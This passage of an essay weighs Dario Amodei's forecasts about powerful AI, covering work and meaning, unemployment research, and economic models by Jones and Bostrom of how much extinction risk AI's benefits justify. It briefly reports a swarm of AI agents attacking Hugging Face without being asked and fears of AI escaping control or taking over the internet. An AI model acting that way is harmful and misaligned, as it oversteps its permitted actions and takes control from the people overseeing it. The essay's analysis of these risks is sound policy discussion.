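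Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes a world in which nobody needs to work for money from one in which technology makes other efforts unnecessary too. In the second world, a pill could make people as fit as years of cycling would, and a machine could bring up their children better than they could. Amodei's forecast goes partway toward the second world, since he hopes for drugs that improve people's concentration and temper. Bostrom thinks people in such a world could still find value in enjoying themselves, appreciating beauty, and doing things for their own sake. Some purposes would also require human effort by definition, such as keeping a promise to climb a mountain on foot or carrying on a family tradition.

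Relationships are the strongest part of Amodei's answer, since someone else usually can't take a friend's place. But he also uses his sister's experience with Claude to argue that a human touch won't protect many jobs. If people come to prefer AI's patience in a doctor or a therapist, some may prefer it in a friend too. He acknowledges a version of this danger in 2026, when he imagines that people might become addicted to AI, or might let it tell them what to do at every moment and end up with a good life but no pride in it.

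Cowen expects the opposite problem, at least for people alive now. He thinks that leisure will eventually grow, but that the stakes of living through such a change will leave people exhausted by too much meaning. He says AI has made him work harder. An earlier forecast of leisure was premature. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week within a century. Skidelsky (2024) points out in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* that incomes in rich countries have grown about fivefold, much as Keynes expected, but full-time hours have fallen only from about 50 a week to 40. People may have kept working because they value work, or because they wanted to buy more.

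### What unemployment can teach about a world without jobs

Research on unemployment initially seems to count against Amodei's view. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in clubs and politics. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, company, a shared purpose, a position in society and something to do. A 1998 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, which followed the same German men over several years, found that unemployment reduced their life satisfaction by much more than the loss of income could explain.

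But unemployed people live in a society that expects them to work, and some of their unhappiness comes from failing to meet that expectation. A 2014 study by Clemens Hetschko and two colleagues found that long-term unemployed Germans become markedly more satisfied with life when they reach retirement. Their days hardly change, but they now count as retired rather than unemployed. Andrew Clark found in British data that losing a job hurts less where more people nearby are also out of work. If nobody had a job, this part of the harm might disappear.

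An experiment in Bangladesh suggests that some of the harm of joblessness would remain even without the shame. Rohingya refugees there live in camps where they have almost no legal way to earn a living, so having no job carries little shame. Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues gave some of them simple paid work for two months and gave others a similar amount of money without requiring work. The work clearly improved people's mental health, and the money alone did not. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay.

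But the refugees had very little else to do. People without jobs in a rich society would have sports, studies, travel and each other, and could organise the kind of shared projects that Jahoda thought work provided. Many retired people already manage this, although most of them can look back on a working life.

The evidence from unemployment applies most directly to the transition, when the first people to lose their jobs will live among neighbours who still have theirs, in a society that still judges people by their work. Amodei writes that people need to break the link between economic value and self-worth. If his four reasons are right, the least able workers would have to break that link first, and they would have the least money while doing it.

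## Whether the promised benefits justify the risk of building frontier AI

Amodei worries about outcomes far worse than unemployment. He thinks powerful AI could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, yet he runs a company that is trying to build it. He justifies this mainly by arguing that the benefits are enormous and that careful companies can make the risks small. Researchers' estimates of how much risk such benefits would justify range from less than 1% to more than 90%.

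### Amodei's argument

The argument has five steps, and Amodei made only some of them in 2024:

1. **The benefits of powerful AI are vast.** This is the main claim of the 2024 essay.
2. **Only the risks could prevent a good future.** Amodei gave this in 2024 as one of his main reasons for concentrating on them.
3. **People will build AI anyway.** He wrote in 2024 that its basic development "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything.
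4. **The size of the risk depends on how people build it.** He mentioned this in 2024 and developed it in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. There he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.
5. **A careful company should therefore take part.** This comes from his later writing. In September 2026 he argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In November he added that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist, a belief that he says led to its founding.

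Amodei calls the mechanism behind the fifth step a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can use them. He also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that the approach works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

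The first and third steps don't work well together as a case for Anthropic, because if other companies would deliver the benefits anyway, Anthropic can't claim them as its reason for taking part. Its case then depends on whether it reduces risk through better practices more than it adds risk by speeding up competition. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured either effect.

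*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers would take bigger gambles than is reasonable for humanity, even if they value their own survival, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer that would have held back at a 50% risk of catastrophe might go ahead once borrowed techniques had cut it to 20%.

### Why Amodei came to support slowing down

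In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises this passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wanted limited rules at first, and much stronger action only if better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" appeared. Mowshowitz quotes Harlan Stewart, who objected that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company had said it should assume that AI might be very hard to make safe until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

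By September, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

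Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now that models are more capable, he believes even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

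In November he outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Replying to Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have America resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country wouldn't be enough.

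Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, who also modelled the economic effects of automation, asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth would justify. He set out two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

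In the first model, AI raises economic growth but carries a small risk of extinction each year. Using it for another year is worthwhile if

growth rate ≥ yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of spending. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and spend about $40,000 a year, so the value is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% risk of extinction, a year of it gains 10% of a year's spending and costs 6%. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and people should switch the AI off at once. Jones says that he made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the decision is.

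How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, then at a 1% yearly risk of extinction they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

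In the second model, people take the whole risk at the moment they adopt AI. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would still be worth taking. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200.

| Wellbeing added by each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite income at once | Infinite income, half the death rate |
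|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row shows why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes do. In that case, a year of life is worth 6 units today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. After Jones's discounting of the future, a lifetime with ordinary growth is worth 325 units. Infinite income raises this only to 350, but infinite income with half the death rate raises it to 467. The acceptable risk is

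1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI),

which gives 7% in the first case and 30% in the second. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two are directly comparable, whereas money soon stops making much difference.

A doubling of life expectancy is among the least certain parts of Amodei's forecast. If AI brought 10% growth but added only ten years of life, the acceptable risk in the middle row would be about 9%. If it added only three years, roughly what curing cancer would add, the acceptable risk would be about 6%. Someone who believes Amodei's forecasts for individual diseases but doubts the one for lifespan should therefore accept much less risk.

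In this model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy a long future that was already going to be prosperous. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90%. Jones explains this with a simpler world in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans would permanently double the population, so a planner who valued every year of life equally would accept up to a 50% risk.

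That conclusion assumes people must choose between building AI now and never building it. Jones says it may be better to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that pausing was best in some cases.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less risk.

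### Bostrom's model of timing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that medicine developed by superintelligent AI would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for an average of 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy if

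(1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

Nearly all of that 97% comes from the assumption about lifespan. If AI added 20 years instead of 1,360, the same formula would give a limit of 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60). If it added three, the limit would be 7%.

Bostrom then considers the case where safety improves over time and people can choose when to launch. He concludes that they should usually launch at once if the initial risk is low and wait a few years if it is higher. Only a very high risk combined with slow progress on safety justifies a much longer wait, or never launching. Very fast progress on safety also favours an early launch, because most of the benefit of waiting comes quickly.

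Caring less about the distant future usually makes waiting more attractive, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If AI would make life much better as well as longer, launching it sooner becomes more attractive.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's analysis, researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so it is often best to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. Amodei also thinks slowing down is most useful when researchers have capable models to study. But he now wants to slow the development of those models, while in many of Bostrom's cases people should speed it up.

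Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of short delays. He assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Far fewer than 2.5% of people die each year now, though the assumption may be reasonable over several decades because people now alive will age.

Bostrom says his calculations don't by themselves support any policy, and he lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military, or companies might build up so much computing power during the pause that AI would advance abruptly once it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. In a version posted online, he says he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, but left it for future work that "might never get done". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised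 the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026).

### What a year's delay would cost

Waiting would only delay the benefits of AI, which is an obvious argument against taking a large risk now. But a delayed cure can't help people who die before it arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Delaying powerful AI by a year would therefore lead to the deaths of at most 0.75% of people now alive, and it would save more of them than that if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

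The true death toll from a delay would almost certainly be lower, because AI wouldn't prevent every death. Delaying AI by a year would delay each cure by about a year, so the only additional deaths would be those the cures would have prevented in that year. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, or 0.12% of the world's population. If AI's only medical achievement were a cure for cancer, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

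Suppose that the extinction risk is 10% and that safety research cuts it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, the fifth by 0.82 and the sixth by 0.66. If 0.75% of people die each year, it would be best to wait five years, even if AI could prevent every death. The risk would by then be 3.3%. With Bostrom's 2.5% death rate, it would be best to launch immediately, because even the first year of waiting would save fewer people than would die during it. If the initial risk were only 1%, a year of waiting would lower it by just 0.2 points and might not be worthwhile at either death rate.

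The 90-day wait in Amodei's November proposal would lead to the deaths of less than 0.2% of people now alive. If he is right that an extra year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, and the risk is more than a few percent, his reasoning supports a delay of at least that long.

The answer also depends on what people count:

| What people count | Assumption about AI or the future | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
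|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Their years of life | AI would add ten years to each life | 0.15 points |
| Their years of life | AI would let everyone live another 1,400 years | 0.75 points |
| Lives, including future generations | 12 billion people will be born in the next century | 0.3 points |
| Lives, including future generations | A trillion people will be born in the future | 0.006 points |

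In the second row, each person who dies during the delay loses ten years, while the average person would lose 50 to extinction. In the third, a person loses 1,400 years in either case, so the threshold returns to 0.75. Very long lifespans can justify a huge risk when the only alternative is never building AI, but to avoid a one-year delay they justify a risk no greater than the share of people who die in that year.

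Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, because they would lose very little from a short delay and extinction would prevent them from existing. This result differs from Jones's because people in his model must give up AI's benefits forever if they refuse the risk.

The best reply to these figures is that a pause might become permanent. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life and a one-year pause had a 5% chance of never ending, that chance alone would reduce average life expectancy by a year, as much as an extra 1.7 percentage points of extinction risk would.

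### Whether specialised AI could deliver the cures

People might be able to get many of the medical benefits without building AI that can do almost everything. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes but can't plan a cyberattack, and other specialised systems already design antibiotics and other drugs. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader complained that Bostrom had modelled many rates of progress on AI safety but had not estimated the chance that biotechnology would extend lives by other means.

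Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligent AI if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, since most people alive today could then expect to survive the wait. But he doubts that less advanced AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people worldwide. The same delays would affect treatments from more powerful AI, at least at first.

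A stronger reply is that specialised tools each do only a small part of research, while a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do most of it. A system that could plan experiments, direct technicians and invent new methods might have nearly all the abilities that make general AI dangerous. Some specialised systems are dangerous too, since one that designs helpful viruses might also help design harmful ones.

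Specialised AI could still weaken the case for taking a large risk, even if it didn't match the compressed 21st century. If it could eventually prevent half of the deaths that general AI would prevent, delaying general AI would lead to half as many extra deaths. The threshold for a year's delay would then fall from 0.75 points to about 0.38.

### Whether people have agreed to the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects to both Bostrom and Amodei that a surgeon normally needs a patient's consent, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it accepts the risk of building superintelligent AI. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people. He fears that Amodei might launch a superintelligent system without that consent.

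The surgery comparison also obscures large differences between people. By Bostrom's formula, if AI added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with eight years left would live longer on average with AI as long as the extinction risk was below 71%. For a ten-year-old with 65 years left, the risk would have to be below 24%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want AI soon. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

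Many people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that people want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard his framework as the whole of ethics, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Governments do spend this way, but they can favour current citizens and still refuse to risk everyone's survival.

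Another reader objected that Bostrom compares only ordinary life, greatly extended life and extinction. If the people who controlled AI used it to permanently dominate everyone else, the survivors might be worse off than if they had died. Including that possibility would lower the level of risk that people should accept.

One could reasonably reply to the demand for consent that people haven't agreed to delay either. A patient with a fatal disease might want AI as soon as possible, and a majority vote for a pause would make that patient wait. But voters could reverse their decision to pause, unlike an extinction. Amodei partly accepts the demand for consent. He wrote in September that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it more time to decide.

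### Whether Amodei can be trusted to make the case

In 2024, Amodei worried about sounding like a propagandist or seeming to distract people from AI's dangers. That worry applies even more to his November 2026 investor video, because its viewers could buy Anthropic's shares, which gave him an obvious reason to make his forecast sound certain.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, makes a related criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors while preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, so it would benefit most from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay about AI's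 dangers also read as a positioning statement.

On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably signed for very different reasons.

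The conflict of interest doesn't make Amodei's forecast wrong. He published most of it two years before the share sale, and other people can check his reasoning about biology. His support for outside evaluators and binding rules and the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth are also some evidence that he is sincere. Häggström thinks glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does, but those could bias him just as much.

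The bias matters most for the estimates that outsiders can't easily check. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much another year of safety work would reduce that risk. AI companies have the best information about both, and they would lose money if the answers favoured a long delay. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic should be able to report accidents and broken promises, but they have no established way to measure the chance of extinction.
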